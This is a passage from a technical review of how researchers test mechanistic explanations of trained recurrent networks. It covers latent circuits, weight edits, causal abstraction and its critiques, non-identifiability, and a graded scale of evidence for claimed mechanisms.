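The nonlinearity causes a further problem. Suppose a unit has loadings of 0.6 on one node and 0.8 on another, and the nodes receive net inputs of 1 and −1. The nodes' activities are then 1 and 0, so the model predicts an activity of 0.6 for the unit. But the unit's own net input is $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$, so it is silent. Langdon and Engel derive the relation between the weights in the region where all net inputs are positive, and it holds everywhere because weights are constants. The behaviour of an edited network is less certain, because the context node can suppress the colour node's response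 to colour only by pushing that node below threshold, which is outside this region. Above threshold, a ReLU node adds up its inputs, so inhibition lowers its activity but does not change its response to colour.

Because of these approximations, the edit has to be tried in the real network. Langdon and Engel checked one of the approximations by fitting ReLU circuits to networks with a smoother activation function. The fitted connections still matched the networks' weights about as well as before.

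### Activity, weights and choices

In the first of three tests of the circuit, the researchers projected the network's activity onto differences between columns of $Q$, such as the column for right motion minus the one for left motion. Motion evidence separated the trajectories along this motion axis much more in the motion context than in the colour context. Colour evidence likewise separated them along the colour axis much more in the colour context. This agrees with the suppression mechanism but adds little evidence beyond the fit, which already makes activity along each column resemble the activity of the matching node.

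Langdon and Engel then compared the circuit's connections with $Q^\top WQ$ and found a correlation of 0.89. This is better evidence, because they fitted the circuit without using the weights. Some of the agreement could still come from the task, since any circuit that does it needs certain connections. To estimate how much the task alone determines, they shuffled the activity between trial conditions, keeping each trial's inputs and outputs together, and fitted new circuits. These did the task almost as well. But in their example, the new circuit's connections correlated at only 0.45 with those of the best circuit fitted to the real activity, compared with 0.99 for another circuit fitted to the real activity.

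Finally, they edited the network's weights and measured its choices.

| Change in the small circuit | Change in the network's weights | Predicted effect | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken the inhibition from the motion-context node to both colour nodes | Add a multiple of $(q_{\text{red}}+q_{\text{green}})\,q_{\text{motion context}}^\top$ | Colour begins to influence choices in the motion context | Colour influenced choices in the motion context |
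| Weaken the excitation from the red node to the right-choice node | Subtract a multiple of $q_{\text{right choice}}\,q_{\text{red}}^\top$ | Fewer right choices in the colour context | Fewer right choices in the colour context |

The two edits produced different errors, and the small circuit predicted both. These predictions are much stronger evidence than the circuit's fit to the data, because the edited networks made choices that were not in that data. However, Langdon and Engel show the agreement as maps of the percentage of right choices for each combination of motion and colour, and describe the effects as similar. A numerical comparison across all combinations would show whether the circuit also predicts the size of the effects.

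The test also needs a matched control. An edit $\epsilon\, ab^\top$ has the same size for any vectors $a$ and $b$ of length 1, but if $b$ is orthogonal to the columns of $Q$, the edit barely changes the units' inputs during normal activity, so it is a poor control. A better control keeps $b = q_j$ and chooses $a$ outside the subspace. The same node then changes the units' inputs by the same amount, but the small circuit predicts no effect on choices.

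### Axes found by correlation

Instead of fitting a circuit, researchers often look for a direction in the activity that correlates with a task variable. Langdon and Engel trained a linear decoder to read the strength of motion from the same network. Along the decoder's axis, motion was as visible in the colour context, where it is irrelevant, as in the motion context, so by this measure the network does not suppress it.

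They then pushed the activity along each axis by the same amount. In the motion context, pushing along the circuit's motion axis shifted choices to the right, as expected if the push mimics rightward motion. Pushing along the decoder's axis had little effect. So the network contains information about irrelevant motion in a direction that hardly influences its choices.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to correlation methods, because a decoder's weights are not the pattern of activity that motion produces. If unit 1 carries a motion signal plus noise and unit 2 carries only the same noise, the best decoder subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, even though motion never affects unit 2. A fairer test would perturb the network along the average difference in activity between right and left motion.

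### What suppression means for the selection vector

Suppression seems to conflict with the selection-vector account, in which irrelevant evidence enters the network and the recurrent dynamics discard it. Langdon and Engel looked for a selection vector in 200 of their own networks and found one. The largest eigenvalue was close to 0, the value for a memory in continuous time, and the relevant input overlapped more with the matching left eigenvector than the irrelevant input did. They conclude that the selection vector is a local linear description of the inhibitory circuit. (They took the derivatives at a point given by a regression, not at a fixed point they had searched for.)

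A silenced node shows how both accounts can be true. When the context node pushes a colour node below threshold, the slope of the colour node's activation function is zero, so a small colour input has no effect on the rest of the circuit. This is input modulation if one describes the circuit by its activities and selection-vector modulation if one describes it by its net inputs, although the connections are the same.

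The circuit also makes predictions that the linear description can't. In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) fitted latent circuits to ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks. The ReLU and sigmoid networks suppressed irrelevant evidence by inhibition. In the tanh networks, the context node instead drove the irrelevant nodes so high that further input barely changed their activity. Both mechanisms put the irrelevant nodes on a flat part of the activation function, so the linear model shows little response near either state.

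Strong irrelevant input should push an inhibited node back above threshold but a saturated node further into saturation. When the researchers made irrelevant evidence stronger than in training, it began to influence the ReLU and sigmoid networks but not the tanh networks, as expected from the circuits. Suppression by inhibition is therefore not a general solution to this task, and a finding from one type of network may not hold for another.

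The evidence from monkeys is weaker. Langdon and Engel refitted the prefrontal recordings of Mante and colleagues and found an axis for each feature along which the activity suppressed irrelevant evidence. When they forced the connections between nodes to be zero, they found other axes with much less suppression. The subspace of the full circuit contained only 11% of the variance in one monkey and 7% in the other. The activity suppressed irrelevant evidence less on trials where the monkeys chose wrongly, which supports a link to behaviour. However, nobody has edited the connections or pushed the activity along these axes in monkeys.

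### Different wiring, same activity

Langdon and Engel tested whether the data determine a single small circuit by fitting 100 circuits to each of the 200 networks from random starting values and keeping the ten for each network that best predicted test data. The best circuit's connections had an average correlation of 0.98 with those of the other nine for the same network. Connections varied about four times as much between networks as within them, and formed three clusters. Circuits in all three clusters used inhibition to suppress irrelevant evidence, but those in two clusters favoured one direction of evidence and compensated elsewhere in the circuit.

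This near-uniqueness holds for a circuit with eight ReLU nodes whose identities come from the task's inputs and outputs, but not for the network's full set of weights. If a matrix $B$ satisfies $By = 0$ for every state $y$ that the network visits, replacing $W$ with $W+B$ leaves all the activity unchanged. If the activity of a 200-unit network occupied only eight dimensions, that activity would determine eight combinations of each unit's 200 incoming weights and leave the other 192 free.

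*Enhancing the causal predictive power in recurrent network models of neural dynamics* (Zhang, 2025) tests how this freedom affects predictions. Zhang and a co-author trained a 200-unit network on a delayed decision task, then trained "twin" networks to reproduce the activity of each of its units. The twins matched the original almost perfectly on normal trials, but when the original and a twin received the same patterned perturbations, their trajectories diverged drastically. Latent circuits fitted to all the networks had the same connections, and perturbations aligned with this shared structure had very similar effects in all of them.

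The algebra explains both results. A push outside the usual subspace makes the arbitrary matrix $B$ matter. Inside the subspace, $BQ = 0$, so $Q^\top(W+B)Q = Q^\top WQ$, and all the twins share the same small circuit. By the same algebra, a perfect fit would guarantee perfect agreement between the circuit and the network's weights if the activity varied enough within an exactly invariant subspace. Their correlation of 0.89 therefore shows how nearly these conditions hold, and is not wholly independent of the fit.

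Low-rank networks have a similar ambiguity, which Kim, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows*, analyse in detail. Without external input, unit $i$ of such a network has activity $\phi(m_i\cdot z)$, where $z$ holds the few latent variables, and feeds back into them with weights $n_i$. Kim and colleagues identify three sources of ambiguity:

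- The activity determines the latent variables only up to a linear transformation, so different choices of axes give different connections. Langdon and Engel limit this by tying each node to an input or output.
- The distribution of the $m_i$ across units can be recovered only from enough units, and only if the latent variables explore all their dimensions.
- Units with the same $m_i$ have the same activity, so in a large network only the average of their $n_i$ matters.

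For example, two units with equal activity and feedback weights of 1 and 3 have the same combined effect as two units with weights of 2 and 2. Silencing one unit from each pair could leave a weight of 3 in one network and 2 in the other, so silencing can reveal a difference that doesn't show up in recordings of normal activity.

Kim and colleagues infer a distribution over weights that would produce the same dynamics, rather than a single set of weights. They choose the maximum-entropy distribution, which adds the least structure beyond what the data and their other constraints require. They tested the method on a 1,000-unit network with four stable states, built from four groups of units. Clustering weights drawn from the inferred distribution recovered the four groups. The single fit from Valente and colleagues' method also reproduced the dynamics, but clustering its weights did not recover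 the groups. Silencing one group in the original network left about two stable states. Silencing a group inferred from the distribution had a similar effect, but silencing a group found from the single fit did not.

The method requires a value for how much the feedback weights vary among units with the same $m_i$, which normal activity can't determine. It recovered the groups when Kim and colleagues used the true value, and they suggest that perturbations could help determine it in practice. Maximum entropy is a sensible way to avoid inventing structure, but a trained network's weights may have more structure than its activity requires.

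Known constraints on the wiring can also narrow the possibilities. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues simulated two brain areas with either one-way or two-way connections between them, and the two versions had nearly identical average activity. The researchers fitted a standard network to each version, along with a network that included features of real cortex, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons and inhibition that stays within one area. The standard network fitted normal trials slightly better, but when the researchers activated or silenced one area, its predictions of how often the circuit would respond were wrong by 48.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the other network.

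### Repeating the test

Someone repeating such a test on another trained network could proceed in this order:

1. Decide what each node represents, choose an activation function that matches the network's, and set aside test trials.
2. Fit many circuits from random starting values. Keep those that best predict the test trials and check that their connections agree. If they don't, treat the circuits as rivals and look for edits on which their predictions differ.
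3. Fit circuits to shuffled activity to see how far the task alone determines the connections.
4. Measure how much of $WQ$ lies outside the subspace, by dividing the size of $WQ - QQ^\top WQ$ by the size of $WQ$. A value of 0 means exact invariance of the weights. Then compare $w$ with $Q^\top WQ$ entry by entry, since a correlation ignores errors in overall scale.
5. Edit the small circuit first. For several values of $\epsilon$, record the choices it predicts in every condition, including those that should not change.
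6. Add the matching multiples of $q_iq_j^\top$ to the network's weights without retraining it. Apply matched controls of the same size, including edits that send the activity of node $j$ outside the subspace.
7. Compare predicted and observed choices in each condition, and check how much of the edited network's activity still lies in the subspace. If much of it has left, a failed prediction may mean that the edit was too large for the translation, so repeat the test with a smaller $\epsilon$.
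8. Repeat the whole procedure in independently trained networks, including some with a different activation function.

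## Deciding whether a mechanism is confirmed

Langdon and Engel's small circuit correctly predicted how a network's choices would change after an edit to its weights. Few explanations of recurrent networks have passed such a direct test. Researchers judge explanations by several different standards, and whether this result confirms the mechanism depends on which one they apply.

### Five standards

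The easiest standard to meet is accurate description, which requires that the fixed points exist, the network's states pass near them, and the linear model holds there. A stricter standard is correct prediction of the network's behaviour on inputs that weren't used to build the explanation. Necessity means that the network can't do the task, or some specified part of it, without the mechanism, and sufficiency means that the mechanism can do it alone. The most demanding standard is correct prediction of the effects of interventions on the state or the weights, including changes that never happen in ordinary use.

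A component can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary, or the reverse. If a network has two complete copies of a memory and either can drive the output, each copy is sufficient but neither is necessary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and argues that it explains why causal experiments on neural networks can support several incompatible explanations. Conversely, a constant input that keeps the units in their working range may be necessary for every memory without storing any of them.

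A mechanism can be necessary for a particular network without being necessary for the task. An ordinarily trained flip-flop network may need its stable fixed points, but Qian and Pehlevan trained a network to do the same task without them.

### Matching interventions on a network and an algorithm

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, turn the last standard into a definition. They treat both the network and a proposed algorithm as causal models, each with a set of variables and a rule for computing every variable from the others. One map, $\tau$, translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. Another, $\omega$, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

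$$\tau\bigl(\text{Run}(N_i)\bigr) = \text{Run}\bigl(A_{\omega(i)}\bigr)$$

for every intervention $i$ that has a translation. Here $N_i$ is the network after the intervention and $A_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the matching one. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as intervening on the algorithm directly.

The usual test is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, the base and the source, and replaces part of the base run's activity with the corresponding activity from the source run. The experimenter then makes the same replacement in the algorithm and compares its output with the network's.

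A recurrent network feeds its state back into itself, but one can remove the loop by treating the state at each time step as a separate variable. The two-unit network used throughout makes a good example. Its proposed algorithm has one variable, a running total $s_t = s_{t-1} + u_1 + u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the inputs to the two units. The map is the stored value, $\tau(h) = \ell^\top h$ with $\ell = (1,1)$, which follows the same rule, so the network and the algorithm agree at every step. As in ablation, one sets the total to $v$ by adding $(v - \ell^\top h)$ times the right eigenvector $(1,0)$ to the state. Suppose the base run stores 3 and the source run stores −1:

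| Moment | Network state | Stored value $\ell^\top h$ | Algorithm's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base run, before the swap | (2, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| After inserting the source run's total | (−2, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| One step later, with input (0, 2) | (−1.5, 2.5) | 1 | 1 |
| Five more steps without input | (0.92, 0.08) | 1 | 1 |

The stored value matches throughout, but an output that depends only on unit 1 has the wrong sign just after the new input and takes two more steps to become positive. The claim therefore has to specify when to compare the outputs. The match also depends on the choice of map. If $\tau$ were the activity of unit 1, which is the position along the attractor, the match would fail even without an intervention. The network moves from $(2,1)$ to $(2.5, 0.5)$, so the total read from unit 1 would rise from 2 to 2.5 without any input.

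Trained networks match their algorithms only approximately, so Geiger and colleagues also define a graded version, which requires a distance measure, a probability distribution over interventions and a statistic to summarise the results. A common choice is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

When the mechanism is a memory, this score can depend heavily on the delays tested. Consider a one-unit network that keeps 99% of its total at each step. A swap sets the total to −1, and an input of 0.5 arrives $k$ steps later. A perfect memory would then hold −0.5, but the network holds $0.5 - 0.99^k$. If the output is the sign of the total, the accuracy is 100% for delays up to 68 steps and 0% for longer ones.

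Discrete memories need a different map, and Geiger and colleagues show how to build one, using bubble sort as an example. This algorithm passes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are out of order. They start with separate variables for every pass, merge them, and keep only the values at which the list settles. For a flip-flop network, one could similarly label each state with the memory it would reach without further input. By definition, the label then stays the same until the next pulse, so the test is whether each pulse changes it correctly from every state the network visits.

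### When the map is too flexible

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, object that causal abstraction says almost nothing if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. They prove that any algorithm for a task can then be matched to any network, under five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, like the set of all finite texts.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states in every layer.
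- Every layer has some hidden state that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and has enough layers, to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network does the task correctly.

Under these conditions, each hidden state identifies the input that produced it. A complicated enough map can therefore match each swap to a hidden state that produces the output the algorithm would give after that swap. The theorem covers only interventions that insert values from other runs.

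Their experiments show that computers can learn such maps in practice. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of objects and has to classify whether both pairs match or both differ. With linear maps, two plausible algorithms became much harder to match to the network in the third layer. With nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect in all three layers. Even in untrained networks, the most flexible maps reached an accuracy of over 80%.

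Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on naming the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. Yet a nonlinear map matched it almost perfectly to an algorithm for the task at every stage, including before training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance more closely. But a learned map failed when the test sentences contained new names.

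The theorem applies to networks without loops, so a recurrent network must first be unrolled over a fixed number of steps. An attractor tends to violate the second condition because it brings states with different histories together. But in exact arithmetic many networks only shrink the differences between these states and never erase them, so it would be unwise to rely on an attractor to violate the condition. Requiring the same map at every step wouldn't solve the problem either, because states at different steps usually differ, and a complicated map could still treat each step separately.

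Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a chosen class of maps. They accept even a match found with unrestricted maps as implementation in a minimal sense, because it allows someone to control the network. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, which an unnatural map is unlikely to help with. In practice, researchers should choose the class of maps before seeing the results and test the match on inputs they didn't use to find the map.

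### Are fixed-point coordinates restricted enough?

A map learned from data can mislead even if it is restricted to linear functions. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that controls the output. A swap then makes the first direction appear to control the second.

The two-unit network can show how this happens if we add a third unit that registers colour but has no effect on the other two. Suppose the base state is $(-0.5, 0, -1)$ and the source state is $(-0.5, 0, 1)$, so the two runs differ only in colour. Swapping the component along $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$ changes the base state to $(0.5, 0, 0)$. The memory is now positive, so someone might wrongly conclude that colour controls it.

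Sutter and colleagues found a realistic case in a language model doing two-digit addition. Earlier work had proposed that the model uses a variable for carrying a one. Sutter's team learned a linear map for which swapping this variable changed the tens digit as predicted. But when they removed the two dimensions the map used, the model still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with 99.1% before. The model may have compensated for the loss, but the result is strong evidence that it doesn't normally use those dimensions to carry.

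A linear map onto fixed-point coordinates is safer because we compute it from the network's derivatives instead of training it to match the algorithm. In the three-unit example, colour doesn't feed into the memory, so the colour entry of the memory's left eigenvector is zero. The map $\ell^\top h$ therefore ignores colour, and a swap along the right eigenvector leaves the colour unit unchanged.

This protection depends on the memory's eigenvalue differing from the others. If the colour unit also had an eigenvalue of 1, any mixture of the two left eigenvectors would be a left eigenvector too, and the misleading map would be possible again. A sheet of slow points like the one in the moving-average network has this problem, so the inputs or the readout have to determine which coordinate represents which value. On a curved line attractor, the left eigenvector also changes from point to point,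 so a single linear map may hold only over a short stretch.

With these limits, a linear map onto fixed-point coordinates is restricted enough in advance if researchers also decide beforehand how to choose the fixed point and the mode. A successful match still doesn't rule out a second mechanism elsewhere in the network, so researchers should check the match by removing the coordinate.

### More than one explanation of the same network

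In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained very small networks on logical functions so they could enumerate the possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

In one network, 85 subnetworks each did the task perfectly alone. The units of each subnetwork could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. A search starting from two candidate algorithms found 159 perfect matches between the algorithms and the network's units. Both algorithms had matches, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique. In a larger set of networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one such match.

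These numbers probably overstate the problem for recurrent networks. XOR has only four input patterns (apart from noise), which many different algorithms can fit. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A recurrent network that must handle many input sequences and delays should similarly allow fewer explanations.

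A given network with a constant input has only one set of fixed points, but identifying that set doesn't establish what role the points play in the network's behaviour or how the network maps to an algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that there can be several maps even between a given pair of models.

Two explanations can differ without conflicting. For example, the selection vector and Langdon and Engel's inhibitory circuit describe the same network at different levels. A practical rule is to treat two explanations as rivals only if they predict different results for some intervention, as the explanations for networks P and Q do.

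Uniqueness matters for confirming a mechanism, though Méloux and colleagues suggest it may not matter if the goal is to predict or control a network. Someone who wants to erase a network's memory by removing a line attractor needs to know whether the network has another copy.

### Do the variables have to be parts?

Philosophers of science disagree about whether a dynamical model explains anything if its variables don't correspond to parts of the system. Craver holds that explaining a phenomenon means describing the parts that produce it, what they do and how they are organised. In 2011, Kaplan and Craver applied this view to neuroscience, requiring that an explanatory model's variables correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and that the dependencies between variables correspond to causal relations. They allow the model to leave out detail.

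One of their examples of a model that fails is itself a fixed-point explanation. People who wag both index fingers from side to side in parallel tend to switch to mirror-image movements as they speed up. The Haken–Kelso–Bunz model describes this with the phase difference $\phi$ between the fingers, which is 0 for mirror-image and $\pi$ for parallel movement:

$$\dot\phi = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi ,$$

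where $a$ and $b$ are positive. Both patterns are fixed points. The slope of the right-hand side is $-a-4b$ at $\phi=0$, so mirror-image movement is always stable. At $\phi=\pi$ the slope is $a-4b$, so parallel movement is stable only while $b > a/4$. In the model, $b/a$ falls as the fingers speed up, until only mirror-image movement is stable.

Kaplan and Craver argue that the equation describes the switch without explaining it, because nothing in the equation corresponds to a part of the nervous system. Chemero and Silberstein had argued in 2008 that a model explains a phenomenon if it describes it accurately and predicts what would have happened in other circumstances.

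Ross defended another kind of dynamical explanation in 2015. Many neurons with different ion channels start firing at a very low rate when their input passes a threshold. Mathematicians have shown that detailed models of these neurons all reduce to one simple model, in which a stable fixed point and an unstable one meet and disappear at the threshold. According to Ross, the simple model explains why such different neurons behave alike, and it can do so because it leaves out their differences.

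Researchers can inspect every unit and weight in a trained network, so much of this dispute becomes a question about evidence. The stored value $\ell^\top h$ is a weighted sum of the units' activities. If such a sum counts as a component, a fixed-point explanation can meet Kaplan and Craver's requirement, and state pushes can show whether the dependencies are causal. Chemero and Silberstein's standard requires similar evidence if "other circumstances" include pushes. The remaining disagreement is over whether a weighted sum should count as a component, and it seems reasonable to count it as one when the aim is to predict what a network will do. Ross's kind of explanation is more relevant to claims about many networks.

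### One network, all seeds or all architectures

An experiment on a single network supports a claim about that network only. A claim about an architecture requires testing networks trained from many random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training examples. A claim about every network that learns the task requires testing different architectures as well.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the geometry and topology of 2,880 flip-flop networks. The networks covered 96 combinations of architecture, activation function, size and regularisation, with 30 seeds each. To compare geometry, they found the linear transformations that made the states of two networks correlate most strongly. By this measure, networks clustered by architecture and activation function, and trained and untrained networks of the same type could be more alike than trained networks of different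 types.

One study compared topology by representing each network's fixed points as a graph, with links giving the probability that a run started near one fixed point would end at another. Networks with different architectures were much more similar by this measure than by their activity. This is a reason not to use similarity of activity to judge whether networks share a mechanism. But the similar graphs don't show that all the networks depend on the structure they share.

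Even if all 30 networks of one kind, trained from different seeds, have a structure, nearly 10% of such networks could still lack it (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, since $0.905^{30} \approx 0.05$). Ordinary training may also never produce a rival mechanism, however many seeds one tries, so "networks trained in this way usually use this mechanism" is a safer claim than "the task requires it".

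### A scale of evidence

The scale below ranks claims about a mechanism by the evidence they need.

| Grade | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The structure exists | Searches from many starting states find the same points, with speeds low enough for the length of the task |
| 2 | It describes ordinary activity | The linear model holds at the states the network visits and beats a forecast of no change |
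| 3 | It predicts new behaviour | Forecasts are right for new inputs, delays or sequence lengths, using rules set in advance |
| 4 | The behaviour depends on it | Removing it causes the predicted loss and little else, while a matched control does not |
| 5 | It predicts interventions | Pushes or edits have the predicted effects, including no effect where the explanation predicts none |
| 6 | Named rivals are excluded | The rivals predict a different result, and the test gives that result in a network known to use the rival mechanism |

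A case gets the highest grade for which it has substantial evidence, even if a control is missing. Sufficiency has no grade of its own because its weight as evidence depends on how researchers built the reduced model. However, a reduced model that predicts the effects of edits supports grade 5.

For the lower grades, the whole analysis is worth repeating on an untrained copy of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper describes a similar result for a language model with random weights, whose activity could still be used to classify the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. A trained network that has been partly reset, or one from midway through training, gives a more demanding comparison.

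For the higher grades, researchers should state what their interventions assume. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists three common assumptions of experiments that replace activity: the chosen parts include every relevant pathway, the replacement doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and the outcome measure reflects the property of interest.

The main cases receive these grades. Each applies to the networks or animals studied, not to every network that can do the task.

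| Case | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop memories and saddles | 3 | Stronger pulses brought the state to a saddle and then past it, in one transition |
| Moving-average network | 3 | Linear models reproduced how the state settles after a pulse, but only roughly for the older value |
| Sine-wave network | 2 | The eigenvalues match the frequencies but don't explain the amplitude |
| Counting networks | 3 | The eigenvalues ranked the successful networks by the longest string they could handle |
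| Line attractor in the sentiment LSTM | 2 | Four predictions held, but long forecasts failed and nobody pushed the state |
| Modifier subspace in the sentiment GRU | 4 | Removing it eliminated the effect of negation, though the control was weak |
| Selection vector in the network of Mante and colleagues | 3 | A brief pulse had different lasting effects in the two contexts |
| Selection by context in monkeys | 2 | Two rival models fit the recordings equally well |
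| Ring attractor in multitask networks | 4 | Removing a group of units stopped the ring from rotating and impaired only delayed responses |
| Kick neurons in networks imitating hidden Markov models | 4 | Silencing them stopped the switching |
| Latent circuit of Langdon and Engel | 5 | Two edits to the weights changed choices as predicted, without a matched control |
| Line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus | 5, for activity only | Pushes along the line lasted and pushes across it faded, but behaviour didn't change |
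| Continuous Thought Machine | 2 | The state follows a moving fixed point, but untrained copies also have attracting points |
| Shared flip-flop topology across architectures | 1 | Most networks had much the same arrangement of fixed points |

The latent circuit account attributes suppression to inhibition. There is also grade 6 evidence against one rival explanation, saturation, from Tolmachev and Engel's test with unusually strong irrelevant input. That test doesn't exclude any other rival.
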